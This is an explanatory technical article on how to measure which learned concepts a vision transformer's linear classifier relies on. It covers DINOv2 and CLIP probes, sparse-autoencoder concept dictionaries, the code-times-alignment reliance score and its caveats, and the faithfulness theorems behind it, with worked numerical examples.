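# Which Learned Visual Concepts a Vision Transformer's Classifier Uses: How Reliance Is Measured and What the Measures Miss

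## Background: tokens, concept dictionaries and linear classifiers

Concept-based interpretability explains a neural network's outputs through recurring patterns, or concepts, in the network's internal numbers. In an image classifier, a concept might correspond to fur, a car wheel, motion blur or the outline of a roof. Researchers can now extract tens of thousands of concepts from a single network, but extraction alone does not show which ones the classifier relies on when it names an image. For vision transformers, a widely used family of networks, that question has a fairly precise mathematical form. Stating it requires knowing what the network stores about an image, how a concept dictionary re-expresses that information, and what a linear classifier does with the result.

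### What a vision transformer stores

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to these patches instead of words. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. The network flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length d. It then adds a learned position embedding, which depends only on the patch's position in the image. The result is a token, one of the vectors that the network updates layer by layer. A token's value at a given layer is its activation.

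Each layer updates the tokens in two steps. In the first, attention, the network computes for every token a set of weights over all the tokens, positive and summing to one. It takes the average of the (linearly transformed) tokens under those weights and adds it to the token it started from. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In the second step a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately and again adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling, with z for the tokens:

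z′ = z + Attention(z), then z_next = z′ + MLP(z′)

Only attention moves information between positions, and it has no distance limit. After a single layer, the token for the top left corner can contain information from anywhere in the picture. A heat map drawn over the image makes it easy to mistake that token for a description of the top left corner.

Patch tokens pick up information from elsewhere in the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) took one patch token at random from the output of a large vision transformer and trained a classifier to name the image's class from that token alone. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, ordinary patch tokens gave the right class 65.8% of the time. That is high for one small patch, though some of the patches lay on the object itself, so not all of the information came from elsewhere. The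 information that did seems to be coarse, since the same test gave 17.1% on a dataset of aircraft models, where the classes look alike.

Some tokens don't correspond to any square of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a class token, which starts as a learned vector, collects information through attention, and gives the classifier a summary of the image at the output. It reached 87.3% on the aircraft test. Darcet and colleagues later added register tokens to fix a problem they had found in a large model, where about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These outliers were mostly in background squares that resembled their neighbours. A linear model could recover the position of only 22.8% of them, against 41.7% of ordinary tokens, yet a single outlier reached 79.1% on the aircraft test. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the network reuses uninformative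 patches as scratch space. They therefore gave it a few extra learned tokens, usually four, to use for this purpose, which most applications discard at the output. The outliers disappeared in networks trained with these tokens.

The fix is still used in *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design that includes four registers by default. The role of registers is less settled. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that one constructed token could largely reproduce the effect of four trained registers on the other tokens, and suggests that registers may serve mainly to hold large activations.

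### DINOv2 and CLIP

Two vision transformers come up again and again in research on visual concepts, and they learned in different ways.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trained a family of models on 142 million images without labels or captions. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. Each copy turns its class token into a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its distribution p_s closer to the teacher's p_t, by minimising −Σ p_t log p_s. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Training also hides some patches from the student and uses a second loss to compare its tokens at those positions with the teacher's tokens for the same patches.

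DINOv2 was trained without labels, but by the team's own count, about 112 million of its 142 million training images either belong to the larger ImageNet collection or were included because they resembled ImageNet pictures. An ImageNet classifier built on DINOv2 therefore classifies images similar to many that DINOv2 was trained on. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has since scaled the method to 7 billion parameters.

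In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text, collected from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which are trained together and output vectors of the same length. Each training step computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others.

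### Linear classifiers, trained or written

Neither model outputs ImageNet classes. To get classes out of DINOv2, researchers train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on top of a frozen network's activations. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool as a way to look inside networks, and reported that classes become easier to separate linearly as the layers get deeper. The probe has one weight vector w_j for each class j. Given an activation a, it computes

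logit_j = a · w_j + b_j

where b_j is a constant, and it picks the class with the highest logit. Training changes only the weight vectors and the constants. On ImageNet, Oquab and colleagues got 84.5% accuracy from the base-size DINOv2 and 86.5% from the largest.

Papers differ in what they use as the classifier's input, a. Oquab and colleagues searched over 52 settings and reported the best. The settings varied, among other things, whether the probe reads the class token alone or also the average of the patch tokens, and whether it reads one layer or four. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes probes that also read the registers. "The DINOv2 classifier" can therefore mean several different classifiers, and a concept that appears only in the registers cannot directly affect the logits of a probe that doesn't read them.

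CLIP can classify images without a trained probe. Someone writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a rabbit.", and the text encoder turns it into a vector. CLIP then compares the image vector with each text vector by cosine similarity and picks the class with the closest text. As Radford and colleagues point out, this is also a linear classifier, with the text vectors as its weights. (Cosine similarity divides by the length of the image vector, but this scales all the logits for an image equally, so their order stays the same.) This method reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any ImageNet labels. Oquab and colleagues measured 85.3% for a trained probe on the same CLIP model.

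The same image encoder can thus be used with two sets of class weights that give different answers. The wording of the text also affects the results, since averaging the text vectors of 80 sentence templates raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a single template. Which concepts a classifier uses depends on both the network and its class weights, so it makes little sense to ask this about DINOv2 or CLIP alone.

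### From neurons to directions

Early work looked for concepts in single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of the activation. This sometimes succeeded, but more often a neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The structure of a transformer also gives reason to doubt that concepts line up with neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that nothing singles out the coordinate axes of the vectors a transformer passes from layer to layer. If the whole space is rotated and the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match, the network computes the same thing with different neurons.

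The leading alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which identifies a concept with a direction in activation space. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) write an activation a with d entries as a = zD, where the rows of D are c unit-length directions and z lists how much of each direction the activation contains. In this formulation, there are many more directions than dimensions (c ≫ d), any two directions are nearly orthogonal (their inner product is below some small ε in absolute value), and only a few entries of z, at most k, are nonzero.

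The conditions depend on one another. A space of 768 dimensions, the size of a base DINOv2 token, has room for at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, but the overlap causes interference. For example, if the "rabbit" and "grass" directions overlap by 0.05 and a token contains 2 units of rabbit, measuring along the grass direction gives 0.1 units of grass even if the token contains no grass. Such errors stay small when eight concepts are active but could swamp the signal when thousands are, which is why sparsity is also necessary.

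Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list representations that do not fit it, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that polysemantic neurons can arise, and dictionary methods can recover interpretable features, even in a network with no more features than neurons. A dictionary full of recognisable concepts therefore does not prove the hypothesis. Fel and colleagues adopt it as a working baseline and question it later in the same paper.

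### Learning a dictionary

If the hypothesis holds even roughly, finding concepts becomes a matrix problem. Run n images through the network and stack all their tokens into a matrix A, one token per row. With t tokens per image, A has nt rows and d columns. Dictionary learning looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD, with Z ≥ 0 and at most k non-zero entries in each row of Z

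Each of the c rows of the dictionary D is an atom, which is a direction in activation space. The code matrix Z has a row for every token and a column for every concept. Each column shows which tokens, in which images, a concept is active on and how strongly. For the base-size DINOv2, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patch tokens, one class token and four registers, so t = 261. Fel and colleagues learned 32,000 atoms for this model.

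Classical methods solve a fresh optimisation problem to find the code of each activation, which gets expensive with hundreds of millions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to produce the codes in one pass. A common version works like this:

1. Encode: multiply the activation a by a learned matrix, add a learned constant to each entry and set negative results to zero. This gives c candidate codes.
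2. Keep the k largest codes and set the rest to zero.
3. Decode: multiply each surviving code by its atom and add up the results, giving the reconstruction â = zD.
4. Penalise the error ‖a − â‖², adjust the encoder and the atoms to reduce it, and repeat with more tokens.

The older method skips step 2 and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the codes. Barez and colleagues describe two side effects. The penalty shrinks codes even when a concept is plainly present, which affects any later score that multiplies by the code. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms to compensate, so researchers usually fix the atoms at length one.

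The difference a − â is the reconstruction error. The original classifier takes a as input, including this error, so it may use information that no concept in the dictionary represents.

Sparse autoencoders are one of several ways to learn a concept dictionary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that older extraction methods minimise the same error, ‖A − ZD‖², under different constraints. The clustering method k-means assigns each activation exactly one concept, so it cannot represent a dog on a lawn as dog plus lawn. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be perpendicular, which limits their number to d, but it allows codes to be negative and dense. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every entry of both matrices to be zero or positive, so concepts can only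 be added together, like parts of a whole. It also needs non-negative activations, which are found in many older image networks but generally not in transformer tokens.

A method can reconstruct well without finding the same concepts each time. On ResNet-50, an older image network, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error (0.54, compared with 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means), but its concepts changed the most when the researchers extracted them again from a different subset of the images.

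### Present, decodable, used

All of these methods choose atoms for how well they reconstruct activations, without using the classifier. In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues give the example of St Bernard pictures, many of which include grass. A "grass" concept may be important for describing the network's activations, even though the network may not need it to recognise the dog. The classifier might instead rely on the grass, but the dictionary alone can't show whether it does.

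The grass concept is *present* in an image if the dictionary gives it a non-zero code on the image's tokens. This means the dictionary uses the concept to reconstruct those tokens, so whether a concept is present depends on the dictionary.

Grass is *decodable* if a classifier, called a probe, can be trained on the activations to tell pictures with grass from pictures without it. Training the probe requires labels and a human idea of grass, but no concept dictionary. Decodability is easier to achieve than it sounds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of work on language models, cites studies in which probes extracted significant information from networks with randomised features. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows the phrase "decoding from the retina" from neuroscience. A strong enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that would not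 show that the retina recognises objects. A grass probe may also have learned "green" or "outdoors" if those went together with grass in its training pictures. A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes.

The concept "grass" is *used* if changing the amount of it in the activations changes the classifier's output. Belinkov's main complaint about probing is that researchers long concluded, without an argument, that a model used a property because a probe could decode it from the model's representations. One experiment he reviews casts doubt on that inference. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

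That complaint concerns probes attached to a model that already has its own task. The ImageNet probe on DINOv2 is itself the classifier, so its weight vectors determine exactly how the activations it reads become logits. When images contain grass, activation along the grass direction raises the St Bernard logit if that direction points the same way as the St Bernard weight vector, and doesn't change it if the two are perpendicular. The standard reliance score combines how much of a concept the images contain on average with how far its atom points along the class's weights.

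## How probe weights and expected activations combine into a reliance score

The reliance score comes from writing a probe's logits in terms of concepts instead of raw activations. Fel and colleagues set out the steps in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They stack the probe's weight vectors into a matrix W, with one row per class and d columns. Leaving out the constants, the probe turns the token matrix A into logits Y = AWᵀ. Putting the dictionary's approximation A ≈ ZD into this formula gives

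Y = AWᵀ ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ) = ZW′

The matrix W′ = DWᵀ has one row per concept and one column per class. Entry W′_ij is the inner product of atom i with the weight vector of class j, which is the concept's alignment with that class. If an activation gains one unit of concept i and nothing else changes, the logit of class j changes by W′_ij. Regrouping the matrix product is exact, so the only approximation is the dictionary's reconstruction of A. For 32,000 concepts and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, W′ has 32 million entries, which can be computed from the dictionary and the probe without any images.

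A made-up example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three atoms of length one, with invented labels:

- ears = (1, 0)
- snow = (0, 1)
- daylight = (0.6, 0.8)

If the weight vector for "rabbit" is (2, −1), the alignments are 2 for ears, −1 for snow, and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4 for daylight. A unit of ears therefore raises the rabbit logit five times as much as a unit of daylight.

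### Multiplying by the expected code

Alignment alone is a poor measure of reliance, because a concept with a large alignment has little effect if it rarely occurs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, illustrates this with two investments. An investor's capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The coefficients 1.05 and 10, which the paper calls local attributions, are the amounts that one more unit of each investment adds to the capital. Multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested gives the global attribution, which is the investment's total contribution. With 10,000 in the first investment and 100 in the second, the contributions are 10,500 and 1,000, even though the second pays almost ten times as much per unit.

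Some older concept methods use only the local version. TCAV, for example, uses the gradient of the class output along the concept's direction, as Fel and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper. For a linear probe, that gradient is the alignment, so it is the same for every image, whether or not the concept is present.

The score in *Into the Rabbit Hull* is global. Fel and colleagues define

φ = E(Z)W′

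where E(Z) averages the codes over tokens and images and so has one entry per concept. They call φ the concept-importance vector, which is a little confusing, because φ has one entry per class. Multiplying by W′ adds up the concepts:

φ_j = Σ_i E(Z_i) · W′_ij

This is the average logit for class j, as far as the concepts account for it. The score of a single concept i for class j is one term of the sum:

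s_ij = E(Z_i) · W′_ij

The appendix mentions that the concept-wise scores needed to rank concepts can be read from E(Z) and the rows of W′.

Suppose the average codes on rabbit images are 0.5 for ears, 0.2 for snow and 1.5 for daylight. The scores for rabbit are then 1.0, −0.2 and 0.6, and φ for rabbit is their sum, 1.4. Computing the logit from the activations gives the same number. The average reconstructed activation is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 1.4), and its inner product with (2, −1) is 1.4. (Other codes can produce the same activation and logit with different scores, since daylight is itself a mixture of the other two atoms.)

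Fel and colleagues cite a theorem that, for linear classifiers, this kind of score is optimal under certain tests of faithfulness. A simpler advantage of the product is that its scores add up to the classifier's output, which is not true of most ways of ranking features.

### What an average hides

The expected code mixes two quantities:

E(Z_i) = (share of tokens where concept i is active) × (average code where it is active)

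An expected code of 0.5 could mean a code of 0.5 on every token, or a code of 5 on one token in ten. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that rare concepts tended to have large codes when active, and common concepts small ones. Two concepts with the same score may therefore contribute very differently on any given image.

Because the probe is linear, a concept's score is the average of its scores on individual images. A score of 1.0 for ears could mean that ears contribute 1.0 on every rabbit image, or 4.0 on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest. In the second case, a researcher needs the concept's score on a particular image, z_i · W′_ij, to explain why the probe recognised the rabbit in it.

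In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues used scores for individual images to measure two things that the average leaves out. A concept's prevalence is based on how often it scores highest on images of the class. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where it ranks first. For lemons, peel texture ranked first on 90% of the images. A pile of round, yellow objects ranked first on some others, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. A concept with a high score raises the logit, but the network can still misclassify the image.

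### What the concept terms leave out

The concepts do not account for the whole logit. Write e for the reconstruction error, so that a = zD + e. Putting this into the probe's formula from the previous section gives the full expression:

logit_j = Σ_i z_i W′_ij + e · w_j + b_j

The 2023 paper includes the constant b_j in its formula for the logit, while the derivation in *Into the Rabbit Hull* omits it. Omitting b_j doesn't affect the ranking of concepts within a class, because b_j is the same for every image, but it can affect which class gets the highest logit.

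The error term is harder to handle. Fel and colleagues report that their dictionary explains more than 88% of the variance in the activations (R² > 88%), but this doesn't mean that the concepts explain about 88% of the logits. R² depends only on the size of the errors, while their effect on the logit depends on their component along w_j.

If an activation in the example has reconstruction (1.4, 1.4) and error (0.1, 0.2), the error's inner product with the rabbit weights (2, −1) is zero, so the concepts account for the rabbit logit exactly. An error of (0.1, −0.2) has the same length but adds 0.4 to a logit of 1.4. In both cases, the squared length of the error is about 1% of that of the reconstruction.

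When a probe works on the average of many patch tokens, errors that point in random directions largely cancel, but errors that point the same way on every patch are not reduced. Anyone with the activations, the dictionary and the probe can compute e · w_j for each image instead of estimating it.

### Which images to average over

The expected code depends on the images. Suppose ears are much rarer in the dataset as a whole than in rabbit pictures, while snow and daylight are equally common in both:

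| Concept | Alignment with rabbit | Mean code, rabbit images | Score, rabbit images | Mean code, all images | Score, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Snow | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Daylight | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The top concept for "rabbit" is ears when the score is computed on rabbit images, but daylight when it is computed on all images, where daylight scores six times as high as ears. The probe and the dictionary are the same in both cases.

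Both columns are correct, but they describe different averages. The first splits up the rabbit logit of a typical rabbit picture, and the second does the same for a typical picture of anything. The second is poorly suited to learning how the probe recognises rabbits, and more so as the number of classes grows. If a concept occurs in only one of 1,000 equally common classes, averaging over the whole dataset divides its expected code by 1,000, while a concept that occurs everywhere keeps its full value.

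Averaging over rabbit images still ranks daylight second, even though daylight does nothing to separate rabbits from other things. It contributes 0.6 to the rabbit logit both on rabbit images and on all images, so it works like a constant. One remedy is to subtract the all-image scores from the rabbit-image scores, which leaves 0.9 for ears and zero for both snow and daylight.

The subtraction changes the baseline. Ancona and colleagues describe a global attribution as the effect of a feature relative to a reference input. The formula φ = E(Z)W′ uses an activation with no concepts as its reference, while the subtracted version uses the average image. A zero reference is convenient but unrealistic. Fel and colleagues found three concepts that are active across the whole dataset and encode whether a token lies on the left, the right or the bottom of the image. Every ordinary image has these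 regions, so the contribution of such a concept relative to its complete absence is of little interest.

In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues extract concepts from the images of one class, score them on the same images, and repeat the process for each class. Their 2025 paper uses one dictionary for all classes, and its appendix defines the expectation over tokens and samples "in the evaluation set", which could mean all the evaluation images or only those of the class in question. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the same wording.

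In a blog post about the work, Fel and colleagues write that for each ImageNet class, one of the two dominant concepts tends to be active on the object itself. This suggests that they averaged over the images of one class, which makes such a result more likely because it keeps the codes of class-specific concepts large. But a class-specific concept could also be dominant in an average over all images if its alignment were large enough.

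### Which class to compare with

So far the example has had one class, but a classifier has to choose between several. Add a class "fox" with weight vector (0.2, 0.5). Its alignments are 0.2 for ears, 0.5 for snow and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52 for daylight. On rabbit images, the scores compare as follows:

| Concept | Score for rabbit | Score for fox | Rabbit minus fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
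| Snow | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Daylight | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

Daylight raises the rabbit logit by 0.6, which makes it the second most important concept for rabbit. But it raises the fox logit by 0.78, so it favors fox over rabbit when the two are compared.

The difference matters because predictions depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the winner unchanged. Probabilities behave the same way. The standard formula, called softmax, is

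p_j = exp(logit_j) / Σ_m exp(logit_m)

and the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits. Suppose rabbit and fox are the only classes, their constants are equal, and an image has exactly the average codes of rabbit images. With no reconstruction error, its probability of "rabbit" is 60%. Setting the daylight code to zero lowers the rabbit logit from 1.4 to 0.8, as the score predicts, but it lowers the fox logit from 0.98 to 0.20. The probability of "rabbit" goes up to 65%.

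The raw score for one class can be made almost arbitrary without changing any predictions. For example, adding the vector (−2, 1) to the weights of both classes gives rabbit weights of (0, 0) and fox weights of (−1.8, 1.5). The gap between the logits stays the same for every activation, so the classifier's choices and probabilities do too. Every concept now has a score of zero for rabbit, but the differences in the last column of the table don't change.

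Trained probes are less arbitrary than this. Under the usual softmax-based training loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weight vectors of the different classes by amounts that sum to zero, so their average stays where it started. If training begins from small random weights, that average is close to zero, and the raw score for a class is nearly the same as its score relative to the average of all classes. The raw scores of such a probe therefore have a reasonable meaning. The same argument doesn't apply to CLIP used with written class descriptions, because nothing forces the text vectors to average to zero.

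Researchers can also compare a class with a specific rival instead of the average class, and the choice affects how much a concept matters. Fur probably matters a great deal when the probe decides between a St Bernard and a truck, but it mostly cancels between a St Bernard and another large dog because it raises both logits. To find out why a probe chose rabbit over fox, researchers can replace w_rabbit with the difference of the two weight vectors, w_rabbit − w_fox, and leave the rest of the derivation unchanged.

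### What a negative score means

Codes are never negative, so the sign of a score comes from the alignment. A negative score means that the images contain the concept and that it lowers the class's logit. The classifier uses the snow concept, which scores −0.2 on rabbit images, in the sense that removing it would change the output. Such concepts are easy to miss in a list sorted from highest score to lowest, because they appear below concepts that have no effect. Sorting by absolute value avoids this but mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it.

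A concept with a negative score for one class can still favour that class over another, so the sign can flip when two classes are compared, as with daylight. Suppose a third class, "camel", has an alignment of −3 with snow. On rabbit images, snow then contributes −0.2 to the rabbit logit and −0.6 to the camel logit, so it favours rabbit over camel by 0.4.

The score can miss evidence that comes from a concept's absence. Suppose the dictionary has a wheel concept whose alignment with rabbit is −3. Rabbit pictures contain no wheels, so the wheel concept's expected code on them is zero, and so is its score. But the probe may well rely on that alignment to avoid calling bicycles rabbits. Using the average image as the baseline reveals this effect. If the average code for wheels over all images is 0.2, the score relative to that baseline is (0 − 0.2) × (−3) = +0.6, which means that having no wheels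 raises the rabbit logit by 0.6 compared with the average image.

Negative scores also arise from pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. A dictionary with non-negative codes can't represent "the opposite of white" as a negative amount of white, so it needs a second atom. Fel and colleagues found a small number of such pairs, including white and black shirts. If one atom of a pair has an alignment of 0.5 with some class, the other must have an alignment close to −0.5. Both scores then reflect the probe's weight along a single direction, and shouldn't be counted as two findings, one concept that supports the class and another that opposes it.

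Positive and negative scores also complicate matters when researchers want one number per concept for a whole task. *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses such numbers to compare classification with two other tasks, but the definition of φ doesn't include a rule for combining a concept's 1,000 class scores into one. If the scores are added, positive and negative ones cancel. For example, if snow scored −0.2 for rabbit and 0.1 for fox, its total would be −0.1. Adding absolute values would give 0.3, and taking the largest score would give 0.1. Each rule can produce a different list of the most important concepts for the task.

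### Which tokens to average over

The formula Y = AWᵀ gives one row of logits for every token. That fits tasks such as segmentation, where the probe makes a prediction for each patch. An image classifier gives one row of logits per image, so it must first reduce the tokens to a single input, and how it does this determines which codes belong in the score.

Fel and colleagues write that DINOv2's final classifier works on the average of the patch tokens joined to the class token. DINOv2's published classifier code, also available on Hugging Face, includes a one-layer version that joins the two end to end. For the base-size model, the input therefore has 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, and each class has 1,536 weights. The classifier takes both vectors after the network's final rescaling step, so the dictionary also has to describe the rescaled tokens.

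Other probes read the class token alone, and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) reports ImageNet results for both arrangements.

For the joined input, the weight vector of class j has two halves. Call them u_j, which multiplies the class token, and v_j, which multiplies the average patch token. With d_i for the atom of concept i, the score becomes

s_ij = E(Z_i on the class token) · (d_i · u_j) + E(Z_i on patch tokens) · (d_i · v_j)

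Each concept now has two alignments with each class, one for each half of the probe, and each alignment needs its own expected code. Training might give a concept a positive alignment in the class-token half and a negative one in the patch half, which a single row of W′ can't represent.

A simpler calculation would average the codes over all 261 tokens and use one set of weights. This has two problems. The first is that the average includes the four register tokens, which this classifier doesn't use. They can't affect the logits indirectly either, because at the network's output no attention layer remains to carry their contents to other tokens. A concept active only on registers should therefore score zero, but the pooled average would give it a positive expected code.

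The other problem is that the class token makes up half of the classifier's input but is only one of the 261 tokens in the pooled average. Suppose a concept has a code of 2 on the class token and zero on every other token, and its alignment with some class is 2. It adds 4 to that class's logit, but its expected code is 2/261, or about 0.008, so its score is only about 0.015. A second concept with the same alignment and a code of 2 on each of the four registers would score about 0.06 and rank higher, even though it has no effect on the logit.

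It is unclear whether the published scores have this problem. Fel and colleagues define the expectation over tokens without specifying which ones. They also give W a width of d, which is 768 for their model, while the classifier they describe needs 1,536. They may have used a probe on only one kind of token, handled the two halves separately and simplified the notation, or pooled everything. The public materials for their concept viewer, the Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025), don't resolve this. The documented data format includes how often and how strongly each concept is active, but no task scores. The choice of tokens could change the ranking considerably, since Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that are active only on registers.

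Reliance is harder to score for the default classifier in the published DINOv2 code because it also uses earlier layers. It concatenates the class tokens of the last four layers with the average patch token of the last layer, giving 5 × 768 = 3,840 inputs. A dictionary learned from the last layer covers two of these five vectors. Scoring concepts for the other three would require a dictionary for each earlier layer, with its own atoms, codes and alignments.

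## What the optimality theorems prove and what they leave out

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues call E(Z)W′ the "canonical" measure of concept importance for a linear probe. They base this on their 2023 paper, which proved that a concept's code times its alignment is an optimal score on three tests of faithfulness. The result is correct, but it is less clear how much it implies about the classifier, because all three tests involve only changing codes and recording a single logit.

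### Treating concepts like pixels

In the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues adapt attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its effect on the network's output. They cut the network in two at some layer. The first part turns an image into an activation, and the second part, g, turns the activation into the logit of one class. If g receives the reconstruction zD instead of the activation, the logit becomes a function of the codes, so a method designed for pixels can score concepts.

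When g is a linear probe, the methods simplify a great deal. Write c_i = z_i · W′_ij for concept i's contribution to the logit of class j on one image. The logit is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, and seven of the methods in the paper then give these scores:

| Method | How it scores concept i | Score with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the logit as the code changes | W′_ij |
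| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies of the codes | W′_ij |
| VarGrad | Variance of the slope over noisy copies | 0 |
| Gradient × input | Slope times code | c_i |
| Integrated gradients | Code times the average slope on a straight path from zero codes | c_i |
| Occlusion | Drop in the logit when the code goes to zero | c_i |
| RISE | Average logit over random masks that leave concept i alone | ½c_i plus a constant |

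Most of this follows because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Averaging a constant slope leaves it unchanged. Its variance is zero, so VarGrad can't rank concepts. RISE keeps concept i at full strength and multiplies every other code by a random number between 0 and 1. The other concepts then contribute half their usual amount on average, so concept i's score is an amount shared by all concepts plus half of concept i's own contribution.

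Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE therefore all rank concepts by code times alignment, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank them by alignment alone.

The paper's appendix gives ½c_i for integrated gradients as well, but the ½ is a mistake. The derivation leaves the position along the path inside the integral, although the slope doesn't depend on it. Integrated gradients should add up to the logit at the image's codes minus the logit at zero codes, but the halved scores add up to only half that difference. The factor is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect any ranking.

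### TCAV and Sobol indices

Two other scores were already in use. One is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and which starts with concepts that people choose. For the concept "striped", a researcher collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes its weight vector as the concept's direction. The researcher then computes how fast the zebra logit rises as a zebra image's activation moves in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this slope is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

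In a deep network, the slope varies between images, so the TCAV score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With a linear probe, the slope always equals the alignment, so the score is 1 if the alignment is positive, whether it is 2 or 0.001, and 0 otherwise.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced slopes with Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis, because gradients are noisy, and more so the further a layer is from the output. The method multiplies each code by its own random number between 0 and 1 and measures the variance of the output. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of that variance that would remain, on average, if the random numbers for all the other concepts stayed fixed. It includes the effects of the concept's interactions with other concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Sobol indices gave better estimates of the important concepts in deletion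 and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images. *FACE* (2025), a newer method for extracting concepts, still uses them in place of TCAV.

A linear probe has no interactions between concepts, and the random multipliers all have the same variance, so the index for concept i is its squared contribution, c_i², divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 1 gets the same index as one that raises it by 1.

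### Three tests and two theorems

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests of faithfulness from pixels to concepts:

- In concept deletion, or C-Deletion, the researcher sets codes to zero one at a time, starting with the concept that has the highest score, and records the logit after each step. A better score makes the logit fall faster, so a small area under the curve is good.
- Concept insertion, or C-Insertion, starts with all codes at zero and restores them, highest score first. Here a large area is good.
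- C-μFidelity uses random sets of m concepts. For each set, the researcher zeroes the codes and notes how far the logit drops. The result is the correlation between these drops and the summed scores of the sets.

Suppose that a rabbit picture contains four concepts with these made-up contributions to the rabbit logit: ears 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, daylight 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, whiskers 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and snow −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. (The first number in each product is the alignment and the second the code.) With no constant, the logit is 1.1. Deletion then goes as follows:

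| Concepts in order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution: ears, daylight, whiskers, snow | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| By gradient: whiskers, ears, daylight, snow | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| By Sobol index: ears, snow, daylight, whiskers | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing concepts from largest contribution to smallest, as in the first row, lowers the logit at least as much as any other order at every step. After n removals, the logit equals its starting value minus the sum of the removed concepts' contributions, so it is lowest when those are the n largest. The n + 1 largest include the n largest, so the same order gives the lowest logit for every n.

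Theorem 3.1 is essentially that, for a linear readout of the penultimate layer, any score that ranks the concepts in the same order as their contributions is optimal for C-Deletion and C-Insertion. Fel and colleagues prove it with matroids, a tool from combinatorics for showing when always taking the best next item gives the best overall result. Theorem 3.2 is that any score of the form α·c_i + β, with α positive, gives a C-μFidelity correlation of exactly 1. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE satisfy both conditions.

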